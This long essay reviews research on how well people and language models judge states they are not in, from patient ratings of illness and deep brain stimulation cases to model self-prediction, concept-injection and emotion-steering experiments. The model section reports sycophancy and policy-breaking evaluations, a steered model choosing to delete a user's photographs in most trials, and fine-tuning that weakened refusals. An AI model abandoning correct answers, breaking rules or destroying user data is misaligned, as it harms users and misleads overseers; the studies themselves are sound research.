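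Three items from the list show how the test works. People rated a long, unpleasant commute at about 65 and frequent nightmares at 60, and those with neither disease rated lung disease at 54. Suppose lung patients rated their disease at 62 only because they used higher numbers for everything. They would then rate nightmares at 68 and the commute at 73, and the order would stay the same. If they saw only their own disease differently, they would still rate nightmares at 60, and lung disease would move above nightmares.

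The results fitted the second pattern. Patients rated and ranked their own disease higher than people without it did, and the three groups gave the whole list the same average rating. Lung patients and diabetics each rated the other's disease much as healthy people did. For lung disease, the difference between patients and others was small in the ratings but clearer in the rankings.

This rules out a general scale shift, in which patients raise all their numbers. But a patient might still judge other people's troubles by one standard and her own life by another. In one study that Lacey and colleagues cite, older adults rated their own health higher when the top of the scale was perfect health for someone their age than when it was perfect health for a 20-year-old. When the label said only "perfect health", they seemed to think of people their own age. The ranking task couldn't detect a separate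 standard for one's own life, because participants ranked only descriptions of diseases.

When participants rated their own lives, people with neither disease averaged 82.7, diabetics 78.5 and lung patients 73.0. Lung patients who said their own condition was about the same as the one described averaged 72.3, about 10 points below the healthy group, whereas healthy people's rating of the description implied a loss of 28 points. The patients were older than the others and less likely to have been to college, so some of the 10 points may have other causes. Healthy people seem to be right that chronic illness lowers quality of life, but to overestimate the loss nearly threefold.

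Another way to look for a scale shift is to ask people to rate the past again. Suarez-Almazor and Cox did this with 358 people who had had a hip or knee replaced. Before the operation, the patients rated their health at 56.1 on average. Afterwards, they rated their health before the operation at 45.3 on average. If a patient with those two ratings now rates her health at 70, she has gained about 14 points by her original rating and about 25 by the revised one.

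The usual interpretation is that good health has raised her standards, so she now rates her old state below 56. But people who believe that an operation helped them may also remember the time before it as worse than it was. Both explanations predict that the patients with the best health after surgery would lower their earlier ratings most, and they did. No single correction would work for everyone, because about half of the patients lowered their earlier rating by at least 10 points and about a quarter raised it by at least 10.

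Some changes in ratings aren't errors. Health researchers use the term response shift for a change in a person's standards, values or idea of a good life. Lacey and colleagues give the example of a woman who becomes disabled, cares less about physical activity and more about spiritual pursuits, and is happier as a result. Her higher rating is accurate, although before her disability she might not have welcomed the change in values that produced it.

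### People who have left the condition behind

Someone who has recovered from an illness seems to be the ideal judge of life with it, because she has lived both with and without it. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies*, surveyed 195 colostomy patients, 100 of whom had since had their colostomies reversed, and 567 members of the public. They measured how much people valued life with a colostomy by asking how much of their lifespan they would give up to be without it. If ten years with a colostomy seem as good to someone as eight years in full health, the value is 8/10, or 0.8.

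Current patients valued life with a colostomy much more highly than former patients did, and former patients answered much like people who had never had one. Smith and his co-authors suspect that former patients relied on the same general theory of how colostomies affect people that the public has, rather than on their memories of daily life. If so, they lost most of the advantage of having had the experience once they recovered.

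In *After Adversity Strikes*, Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2011) followed people from soon after they lost a limb or received a colostomy, and compared what they predicted and recalled with what they reported at the time. The patients expected to improve more than they did, and they later remembered having been worse off than they had reported. The two errors reinforce each other, because a person who remembers a worse past will think the expected improvement came.

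But former patients may have had a harder time than current ones. Surgeons can reverse only some colostomies, and people seem to adapt less well to a condition they expect to end. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed 71 patients for six months after surgery, 41 with a reversible opening in the bowel and 30 with a permanent one. Whether surgeons can reverse the operation depends mainly on anatomy, so the patients didn't choose their group.

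A week after leaving hospital, patients with reversible operations were slightly more satisfied with their lives than patients with permanent ones (4.44 versus 4.06 out of 7). By six months, satisfaction had fallen to 3.95 in the reversible group and risen to 4.52 in the permanent group, although symptoms bothered both groups about equally. Perhaps people put off adapting to a condition that will soon end, or keep comparing their present life with the better one to come.

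Only 33 people gave ratings at both the start and end of the study, because some of the others had died, withdrawn or already had the reversal. Cancer was also more common in the permanent group, a difference the researchers adjusted for statistically but could not remove. The finding still weakens the case that former patients misremember. People who lived with a colostomy while waiting for a reversal may be reporting accurately that they disliked it.

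Answers about giving up years of life also don't measure only how a condition feels. Dolan's *Thinking about it* starts from the fact that people will often give up a good deal of life expectancy to escape conditions to which they seem largely to adapt. *It must be awful for them* argues that patients and others may rate a condition from different reference points, so neither group is necessarily mistaken. A healthy person sees a colostomy as a loss, whereas a current patient sees it as the way things are. A former patient who has regained normal bowel function also has something to lose. The most useful study would ask the same people at regular intervals before, during and after a temporary colostomy, and compare what they said during it with what they said later.

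If copies are like people in this respect, a trial copy that knows its edit will last a month might not adapt to it as fully as the original would adapt to a permanent one. This inference is weaker for a mood edit than for a colostomy, because a mood edit changes mood directly and may leave little to adapt to.

Patients aren't always more positive than outsiders. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, expected healthy people to underestimate how bad life is with a condition that has no clear outward sign, such as pain. They found that pain patients did value life with pain lower than other people did. An ostomy bag or a dialysis machine is easy to picture and may frighten people more than it should, but pain is hard for an onlooker to picture. Low mood is also hard to see, so outsiders may underestimate how bad it is too.

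### Changing mood with an electrode

Deep brain stimulation can change a person's mood within a single conversation, whereas illness changes it only indirectly, through its effects on their life. Surgeons implant an electrode in the brain and connect it to a battery under the skin, and doctors then adjust the current. Doctors use the treatment mostly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, and sometimes for psychiatric ones.

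In Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness*, the science writer Lone Frank retells a case from *How Happy Is Too Happy?*, a 2012 paper by the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues. A 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. When he needed a new battery for them, Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10 at each one.

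At 1 volt he rated his well-being at about 2 and his anxiety at 8. At 2 volts the ratings were 3 and 6. At 4 volts he rated his well-being at 10, reported no anxiety and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts the feeling was "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety jumped to 7. He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, where both ratings were near normal. The next day he asked for a higher setting, because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused and told him that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that he should be able to feel good events as good. The man accepted this, but after a while he stopped coming to his check-ups.

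In some ways this is better evidence than any comparison of patients with healthy people. One person tried several moods in quick succession and rated them all himself, so differences between people can't explain the ratings. He also made his request at 3 volts, when he was in a fairly normal state rather than euphoric. He based his choice on a very recent memory, which the original would not have if a trial copy told it about a mood edit.

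But his ratings covered only a short session, and he was asking about weeks. Four volts might have felt like a 10 for an hour and led to rash spending by the end of the month. The scale also stops at 10, so someone whose ordinary rating is 10 can't report feeling better than usual. Synofzik's objection was partly about this loss of range, which a single rating of well-being would not show.

In 2003 the neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano treated a woman with severe depression by stimulating a different region. They told her to mention anything she noticed. Nothing happened at the first contact, but when they stimulated the next one she asked whether they were doing something, and described a sudden calm, like the first signs of spring. It vanished when they switched the current off. She hadn't known what to expect, so her own hopes are an unlikely explanation. Yet according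 to Nautilus, the lasting improvement in Mayberg's patients came gradually over months and had nothing to do with euphoria. So the patients' reports in the operating theatre didn't describe life with the implant.

### Which state should decide

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes a Parkinson's patient whose doctors had to decide in which state to consult him. The 62-year-old man had received electrodes in his brain three years earlier. With enough current to control his symptoms, he became manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and was no longer competent to make decisions. A mood stabiliser didn't help. With less current, he regained his insight and normal mood but could not leave his bed.

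No stimulator setting left him both mentally well and able to move. With the stimulator off, he could live in a nursing home, mentally well but bedridden. With it on, he could live on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) recall in a later article that the margin between the two states had narrowed as the disease progressed. His doctors judged him competent when the stimulator was off, so they asked him to choose then. He chose the stimulation, and they had him legally committed to the ward, as he wished.

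The man gave his approval in his unaltered state, so we can't distrust it for the reason people sometimes distrust reports from altered minds, which is that the alteration may have produced the approval. His choice doesn't show that he preferred mania to a normal mood, because he was also choosing between walking and lying in bed. The doctors ranked his two states by his insight and ability to reason, without asking which state felt better. His debts and chaotic behaviour when manic had shown that he lacked both.

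Stopping deep brain stimulation doesn't always restore a patient's earlier judgment. The patient in *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* had no personal or family history of bipolar disorder, and the mania continued long after the stimulation had stopped. An original that edits a copy would not face this problem, because it would remain unedited and could decide for itself. This is an inference from how the invented case is set up. Unlike Leentjens's patient, who could remember what mania was like, the original would have no memory of the edited state.

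### Drugs, relatives and clinicians

All these cases involve one or a few patients who knew they were being treated. A trial with a placebo, an inactive pill that looks like the drug, can separate the drug's effect from the patient's expectations. In *Personality Change During Depression Treatment*, Tang, DeRubeis and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 240 adults with major depression to the antidepressant paroxetine, a placebo or cognitive therapy. Patients filled in a personality questionnaire, and clinicians rated their depression.

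Depression also improved considerably on placebo, but personality hardly changed. Compared with placebo patients whose depression had improved as much, patients on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism (the tendency towards anxiety and other negative feelings) and 3.5 times as much change in extraversion (which covers sociability and positive feeling). These ratios are large partly because the change on placebo was close to zero. Still, the drug seems to have changed how people described themselves more than the improvement in their depression would explain.

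The design can't show whether the patients' personalities had changed, because the only evidence was their own answers. Some patients may also have realized from side effects that they were taking the real drug. The patients had depression, so the trial gives little evidence of what the drug would do to someone whose mood was only somewhat low, like the original's.

Relatives can provide a check on such answers. In a 1986 case in the journal *Pain*, which Nautilus also describes, a woman had an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain and could stimulate herself by pressing a button. She found the stimulation erotic and spent whole days pressing the button. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected to wash and developed a sore on the finger she used. Her family pushed her to seek help. If she had rated her pleasure while pressing the button, the rating might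 have been very high, but it would not have reflected the changes that worried her family.

Lewis, Maier and colleagues (2015) interviewed Parkinson's patients who had received stimulation, and their caregivers. A larger share of caregivers than patients thought the patient's personality had changed. Caregivers may notice what patients can't see in themselves, such as irritability or recklessness. But they may also be comparing the patient with the person they knew before, and they can't observe how he feels. So a patient who reports feeling well and a wife who reports that he has changed can both be right. When they disagree about something observable, such as how much money he has spent, the relative's account deserves more weight.

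### Whether present mood distorts the answer

If people judge their whole lives by how they feel at the moment, a copy edited to be in a good mood would approve of everything, including the edit. The best-known evidence that they do is Schwarz and Clore's *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being* (1983). They telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People were less satisfied on rainy days, but not if the interviewer had first drawn their attention to the weather. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people use their mood as information about their lives unless they notice that it has another source.

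Larger studies have mostly failed to find that mood affects how people rate their lives. In *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?*, Lucas and Lawless (2013) found no reliable link between the day's weather and life satisfaction in survey answers from more than a million Americans. Yap, Wortman and colleagues (2017) ran nine tests with larger samples than the original study and found small, inconsistent effects of mood. When people judge their whole lives, they seem to draw mostly on stable facts and settled opinions, and a passing mood changes their answers very little.

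That is reassuring about ordinary surveys, but less so about a mood edit. Weather and a sad memory change mood slightly and briefly, whereas the electrode raised one man's rating of his well-being from 2 to 10. If a small change in mood doesn't distort judgement, a large and lasting one still might. Mania does seem to, as Leentjens's patient shows. These studies offer almost no evidence about the wide range of moods between a sunny afternoon's and mania, and a modest mood edit would fall within that range.

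### When to ask

Even an accurate report describes only the period to which it refers. Dialysis patients' symptoms, for example, vary from day to day. *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment to Redefine Postdialysis Fatigue* studied 156 patients who answered automated telephone calls four times a day for a week. Many reported more fatigue and worse mood after a session than at similar times on other days. *Diurnal and Daily Symptom Variation in Patients with End Stage Kidney Disease* also found a heavier burden of symptoms on treatment days. A surrogate who answers just after treatment would give a gloomier picture than the same surrogate a day later. Riis and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging about 40 ratings from each patient over seven days.

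Researchers usually worry about asking for a report too late, when memory has faded. Dudzik and Broekens (2023), in *A Valid Self-Report is Never Late, Nor is it Early*, argue that they can also ask too early. On many theories, an emotion develops as a person works out what an event means for their goals, and later for their values and the norms around them. A report taken before this process ends would describe an emotion that is still developing. They offer no data on how long the process takes, but expect it to be quick for simple events. It could presumably take much longer for something as complicated as a change to one's own mind.

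The colostomy patients also rated their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible). The permanent and reversible groups had similar scores a week after leaving hospital, and their scores changed similarly up to one month. The scores separated only between one and six months, to 6.89 for the permanent group and 5.29 for the reversible group. A researcher who had stopped after a month, the length of the trial copy's test, would have concluded that permanence made no difference.

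## What language models report about themselves, before and after an edit

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, are the only systems that researchers can already copy, alter and question while keeping the original for comparison. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples, changes the weights, so its effects last. Steering leaves the weights alone and adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text.

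Researchers have used both methods to test what models report about their own behaviour and internal states. A report here is the text a model produces when asked about itself. Nobody has settled whether models feel anything, and these studies address only how reliable the reports are. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to be especially wary of reports of experience. Models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of inner life, and the same model can play a character who claims to be conscious or one who denies it. Reports of behaviour are easier to check, because researchers can measure what the model does.

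### Asking a model what it would do

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with how they actually behaved. It used nine evaluations, which test for things such as demographic bias, knowledge, lying under pressure and breaking rules while acting as an agent. Each evaluation measures a rate under many conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, each condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. The paper tested six small or mid-sized models, and also Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made twelve entries from six companies.

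The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across the conditions, so it measures relative accuracy. A model that gives the same answer every time scores 0. Llama 3.3 70B did this on sycophancy, predicting that it would never give way on any subject.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
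| The model's answer to the same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's prediction about itself, after seeing its own results on other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model's prediction from those same results | 0.28 |
| The model's prediction about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.28 |
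| The average of other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| The average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance, so the generic question, which leaves the model out, isn't clearly better, but it did no worse. The 0.35 is a less fair comparison because it averages several models' answers, and averaging cancels errors, as it did for people's ratings of jokes. Comparing one model's answers at a time avoids this problem. A model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. If the answers drew on private knowledge, they should have fitted the model's own behaviour much better.

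Perhaps the models behave so similarly that none of them has anything private to know. To check, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the variation in behaviour is specific to each model. If $r$ is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and $c$ is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements, then

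$$\text{share specific to the model} = 1-\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2.$$

With $r$ at 0.6 and $c$ at 0.8, the share would be 44 per cent. The estimate is about 4 per cent for knowledge, since models find the same subjects hard, and as much as 97 per cent for agents that may break a policy. A model can't show much self-knowledge on the knowledge test, so failing it is only weak evidence that the model lacks any. But models' bare reports also scored only 0.01 and 0.08 on the two policy evaluations, where they had the most room to show self-knowledge.

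When models saw how each task began, their predictions on those two evaluations showed a hint of self-knowledge. Predictions about themselves scored 0.11 and 0.22, while predictions about agents in general scored -0.09 and 0.02. However, the average of other models' predictions about themselves did as well, at 0.24 and 0.21.

Asking a model about itself did shift its answers up or down. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models' bare reports put their own rate 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned analyses. It fits the result on the knowledge test, where a high rate is good and models rated themselves higher than agents in general. The more capable models' reports were no more accurate than the smaller ones', although the data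 could not rule out a small improvement.

### How far this resembles surrogation

These results resemble the experiments in which a stranger's rating predicted a person's feelings better than the person's own imagination, in that information about others was a better guide than the forecaster's own view. But the human surrogates were useful because of what they reported, whereas the other models were useful because of their measured behaviour. The average of their bare reports about themselves scored only 0.10. The nearest human equivalent would be a record of what other people did on their dates, without their ratings of how the dates went.

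Blandfort and Pawar also scored the order of the situations, whereas in the speed-dating experiment the score was the distance from a later rating. The average of the other models did help with ordering, which is the harder task for a surrogate.

Other models are also unusually similar surrogates, because companies train them on similar text to behave in similar ways. Surrogates lose their advantage where models differ. On one of the two policy evaluations, the average of other models' behaviour scored -0.09, no better than guessing, as the model of surrogation predicts when agreement between people is low.

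The cases also differ because the student on a speed date had never met the man, while the language model already has the weights that will produce the behaviour. Its failure is more like failing to describe one's own habits than failing to imagine a new experience.

### Reports by fine-tuned models

Training might teach a model to describe its habits. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. They chose a habit that varies widely between models, the gap between how often a model endorses something when that means answering "yes" and how often it does so when that means answering "no". Each training example showed several questions of one kind, asked how many of 100 such questions the model would answer "yes", and gave the model's measured rate as the correct answer.

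All four models then predicted their own gaps better on 40 kinds of question held out of training. Llama's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.93, and that of Google's Gemma from 0.76 to 0.95. But the training also changed the gaps, by an average of 27 percentage points for Llama and 5 for Gemma. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the tuned Llama partly describes the model it used to be, though its predictions correlated more strongly with its new behaviour (0.93) than with its old behaviour (0.74). They also argue that a trained description fits better the less the behaviour changes, but DeepSeek V4 Flash changed least of the four, and its predictions fitted its old behaviour worst, at 0.71.

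Further training on the new behaviour might bring the model's description of itself up to date, but could also change the behaviour again. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, since the training succeeds only when the behaviour stops changing.

Earlier results were more encouraging. In 2024, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict features of their own next answer, such as its second word, and found that models predicted themselves better than other models could. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training, Llama's accuracy rose from 46 to 74 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for always guessing the most common answer. But its reports of how it tends to behave across situations hardly improved, from 0.18 to 0.19.

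Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's next answer is already present in its activations while it works on a prompt, so training only has to connect the model's report to that answer. A tendency across many situations isn't present in any single run. They have not tested this explanation, but it would explain why models can learn to predict their next answer without learning to predict their general tendencies.

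Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that models can sometimes describe a behaviour they acquired through fine-tuning, without being trained to report on themselves. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) shows that a very small adapter, a set of extra weights attached to the model, can produce this ability, and that adding a single steering pattern recovers the full effect. The ability is specific to the subject of the training. One possible explanation is that the same small change pushes the behaviour and the self-description in the same direction, which would make the description accurate even if the model never inspected its behaviour.

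In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), training a model to leave certain ingredients out of dishes raised its compliance from 4 to 90 per cent. But its score for listing the constraints on request fell from 0.48 out of 5 before it had learned them to 0.16 afterwards. The trained model still had some knowledge of its own behaviour, since its statements predicted its choices more accurately than a classifier reading its activations did.

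These findings are easier to reconcile if a deliberately trained habit that shows up everywhere is easier to report than a subtle difference in behavior between situations. A value edit might produce either kind of change.

### Noticing an inserted concept

Steering allows a more direct test, because the researcher knows exactly what changed and when. Lindsey (2026) describes such experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in 2025 by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. To get a pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded the model's activations when it was about to talk about dust and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers might insert a thought, and asked whether it detected one while he added the pattern to its activations.

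Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model answered yes, named the right concept, and noticed the insertion before mentioning the word. The last condition matters because a model that had already mentioned dust could infer the insertion from its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when the concept was inserted at the best strength, about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. In 100 trials without an insertion, none of the public Claude models claimed to detect one.

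These successes could also have come from insertions simply making models say yes more often, but inserting the same concepts didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) shows that this explanation does hold for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. An insertion raised its leaning towards "yes" by the same amount for "Did you detect an injected thought?" and for questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?"

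Even the Claude models failed in most trials. When Lindsey inserted the concept of the ocean, one answer denied detecting anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed," so the insertion had changed the answer even though the model didn't report it. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining that he might insert a thought, just 2 of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the concept.

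Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how an edit can distort a report. He put the word "bread" into an answer where it made no sense, and when he asked Opus 4.1 about it, the model said the word was an accident. When he also inserted the concept of bread into the activations from before that answer, the model said it had intended the word. It seems to have used its earlier activations to judge what it had intended, which is a limited kind of self-knowledge, but anyone who can alter those activations can make the model claim an intention it never had.

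Other researchers have repeated the basic result. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found moderate detection rates and no false alarms, with the strongest results when the model was playing the assistant character it is trained to play. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the effect in an openly available Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. This model usually denied the insertion in its answers, even though its intermediate layers showed signs of detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that giving a model accurate information about how it might introspect raised its detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent. A low detection rate may therefore reflect how the model was prompted.

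Models detect a change more easily than they describe it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts and found that models often notice that something is wrong but name the wrong concept, frequently by guessing a common word. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect insertions but questions whether this shows knowledge of their own state. A model may just notice irregularities in whatever it processes, as a reader notices a misprint.

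Training greatly raises the rates at which models detect and name inserted concepts. Rivera and Africa fine-tuned a model that then detected 95.5 per cent of insertions, with no false alarms, and named 71.2 per cent of concepts not included in the fine-tuning. The training also made the model worse at refusing harmful requests. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that such training may create a new mechanism for one task, so success afterwards doesn't show that the model already had the ability.

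### Steering emotions and asking about them

Researchers have also steered patterns that correspond to emotions, the closest anyone has come to a mood edit in a language model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and extracted a pattern for each emotion from the model's activations. They then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and calculated an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess, for each activity.

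Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model read the name of an activity raised that activity's Elo score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. By the standard formula, an activity the model had chosen half the time against a rival would win about 77 per cent of the time after the first change and about 15 per cent after the second. Steering an emotion can therefore change what a model reports wanting. But the researchers steered only the words that named certain activities, so they changed how good those options looked rather than the model's general mood. They also found no lasting internal activity that represented the assistant's own emotional state.

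Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions and don't claim that Claude feels them. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) accept that the patterns affect Claude's output, but find no sign that they reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) also questions whether the pleasant-to-unpleasant dimension of such patterns functions as real valence.

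Asking a steered model directly about its emotions gives mixed results. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) steered Qwen2.5 models one layer at a time and asked them to choose a label for their current state from six emotions and "neutral". The intended label was the model's first choice in at most 29 of 88 layers for anger and for happiness, and in at most 7 for fear.

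Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied self-ratings, the kind of answer a trial copy would give. At each turn of 100 conversations, they asked eight models to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. They compared each rating with a probe's measurement of the same state from the activations. Steering a state moved the model's rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 cases, so the ratings depend on the activations.

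But the ratings reflected little of the model's state before the question. Where a rating and the probe were reliably related, the state before the question explained 2 per cent of the variation in the rating, and the state after it explained 13.6 per cent. Asking a question shifted the measured state by about three standard deviations, even when the question was about the length of the model's previous answer. The ratings also distinguished poorly between states, since a rating matched its own probe better than the other three in only 9 of 32 cases. All eight models were fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters, though accuracy didn't improve with size within that range.

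Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, ran the most thorough test of whether models report a steered emotion. Ferrara took a pattern other researchers had found, which separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states, and added it to three Llama and Qwen models while they answered ordinary questions. The models were then asked whether anything had changed, and could answer pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, or nothing. Some runs had no steering. In others, the model saw only the text it had written while steered, so Ferrara could tell whether a correct answer needed more than reading that text.

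The models almost never named the pain. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, named it in none of 2,880 steered trials. When Ferrara kept the pattern on during both the question and the answer, at about the strength the original researchers had used, models named pain in at most 1.9 per cent of reports. The two smaller models had false alarm rates below 1 per cent when unmodified.

At a much higher steering strength, Llama named pain in 38 per cent of reports about itself. It also named pain in 38 per cent of neutral passages it was asked to judge as someone else's writing, so the pattern seems to have affected everything Llama wrote about emotion. The results for fear and sadness were somewhat clearer. At that strength, one Qwen model named fear in 37 per cent of reports about itself, compared with 7.5 per cent of neutral passages.

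The pain pattern did change the models' behaviour. Ferrara offered the largest model a choice between a button that would delete the user's photographs and one that would turn on a desk lamp. The model chose to delete the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials with the pain pattern and in 16 to 29 per cent with the sadness pattern. A probe could also tell pain from sadness almost perfectly at the point where the model began its report, but the report didn't reflect the difference.

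At the highest steering strength, an unsteered copy that read the steered Qwen models' answers recognised pain in 15 to 79 per cent of them, depending on the version, while the steered models named pain in at most 3.9 per cent of their reports about themselves. Similarly, caregivers of Parkinson's patients noticed personality changes that the patients did not report.

Ferrara also trained adapters to report the steered states, and their reports were correct every time on new tasks. But when the training covered only some states, the models rarely recognised the others. After learning to report pain but not sadness, Qwen reported every case of sadness as pain. If trial copies behaved the same way, one trained to report familiar moods might confidently misname a new one. Ferrara's models are much smaller than Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which did best in Lindsey's experiments, so larger models may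 report such states more accurately.

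## Arguments about experiences and edits that change what one values

Someone could know exactly how satisfied an experience would leave her and still not know whether to have it, because the experience might change what satisfies her. Philosophers argue about such choices largely because of L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul's main example is having a child. She argues that a childless person can't imagine being a parent well enough to say how good or bad it would be for her, and that by the time she finds out, her preferences may have changed.

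### What imagination cannot supply

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having that kind of experience. Eating durian, a pungent fruit, is a mild example. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, remarks such as "It smells like dead rats" don't convey to someone who has never eaten durian what it tastes like or how much she would value the taste. An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences. Paul calls an experience that does both, as having a child can, a transformative experience.

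Mathony and Messerli set out Paul's argument in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (2022). Paul thinks that to make a large choice authentically, people play through each possible future from the inside, value it by what it would be like to live it, and pick the option with the highest expected value. She calls this cognitive modelling, which is close to what psychologists mean by imagination. A woman who has never had a child can't do this for parenthood, because she doesn't know what it is like. Even if she could, she might value it differently once she became a mother. She therefore can't rank her options. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul concludes that a choice based on imagining parenthood isn't rational, whether the person goes on to have a child or stays childless.

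Psychologists also think that imagination often fails, but for reasons that a forecaster can partly correct. A football fan who fills in a diary of the coming week makes a better forecast, because he already knows what his weeks are like. If Paul is right, no such exercise would help the childless woman, because she lacks knowledge that only having a child can provide.

A prospective parent could instead ask parents, which is surrogation. Paul accepts that other people's testimony carries some information. But a woman whose sister is much happier since having a child, and whose friend is not, needs to know which of them she resembles in the ways that matter. Paul says that people don't know which psychological similarities are relevant, and that no well-documented research had linked personality types with gains in happiness after having a child. The film-goer Sofia had the same difficulty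 finding a critic who shared her taste. In the joke study, people needed to rate about 15 jokes before looking for similar raters helped, but someone deciding whether to have a first child has no earlier experiences of parenthood to compare with other people's.

In another of Paul's examples, the witnesses all agree. In her talk *The Transformative Experience* (2014), she asks her audience to imagine a single chance to become a modern vampire, one that drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they say it is the best thing ever. Since they agree, it no longer matters much which of them you resemble, but the bite itself may have made them say so.

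A person could also ignore her own imagination and go by statistics. Paul argues that someone who did this should not have a child, because the data suggest that parents are less happy than comparable people without children. But she thinks this gives up something important, because people own a decision only if they make it from the first-person perspective, using their own reasons and values. Otherwise they face a future "determined by Big Data or Big Morality".

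Paul proposes that instead of asking how good parenthood would be, a person ask whether she wants to discover what it is like and who she would become. She can answer that without knowing what she will discover, just as someone can decide to try durian out of curiosity. Curiosity is a good enough reason to try a fruit, but a child is a commitment of many years, and curiosity seems a weak reason for taking it on unless the person also has some idea of how the discovery is likely to turn out.

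### Relying on testimony and expected value

Several philosophers think that the childless woman can choose rationally using what she already knows. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that new experiences resemble familiar ones, which gives people partial knowledge of what the new ones are like. Someone who has looked after a nephew for two weeks knows a little about parenthood. They argue that such partial knowledge is often enough to assign probabilities to how desirable the experience would be.

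Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew points out that a person who doesn't know how much she would value parenthood can treat that value as one more uncertain fact about the world. She then needs to know only how much parents value being parents, which she can learn from their testimony without knowing what being a parent is like.

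In his example, parents' testimony shows that 10 per cent of them value parenthood at 10, 60 per cent at 3, and 30 per cent at -12. If the chooser has no reason to think that she differs from them, the expected value for her is

$$0.1\times 10+0.6\times 3+0.3\times(-12)=-0.8.$$

If she values remaining childless at 0, she should remain childless, even though 70 per cent of parents are glad to have their children. The women who learned only a stranger's rating of a speed date used testimony in the same way.

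Pettigrew also replies to Paul's objection about authenticity by distinguishing a parent who consults statistics from someone who makes a moral decision by deferring to the majority. The parent wants to know her own values and uses the statistics as evidence of them, whereas the other person isn't using the majority as evidence of her own moral opinion. *Rational preference in transformative experiences* objects more generally that Paul doesn't engage critically with traditional accounts of decision theory when she ties authentic preferences to imagination.

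Pettigrew's method lets the chooser adjust the probabilities if she has evidence about herself, so it doesn't require her to ignore her own imagination entirely, which would be unwise.

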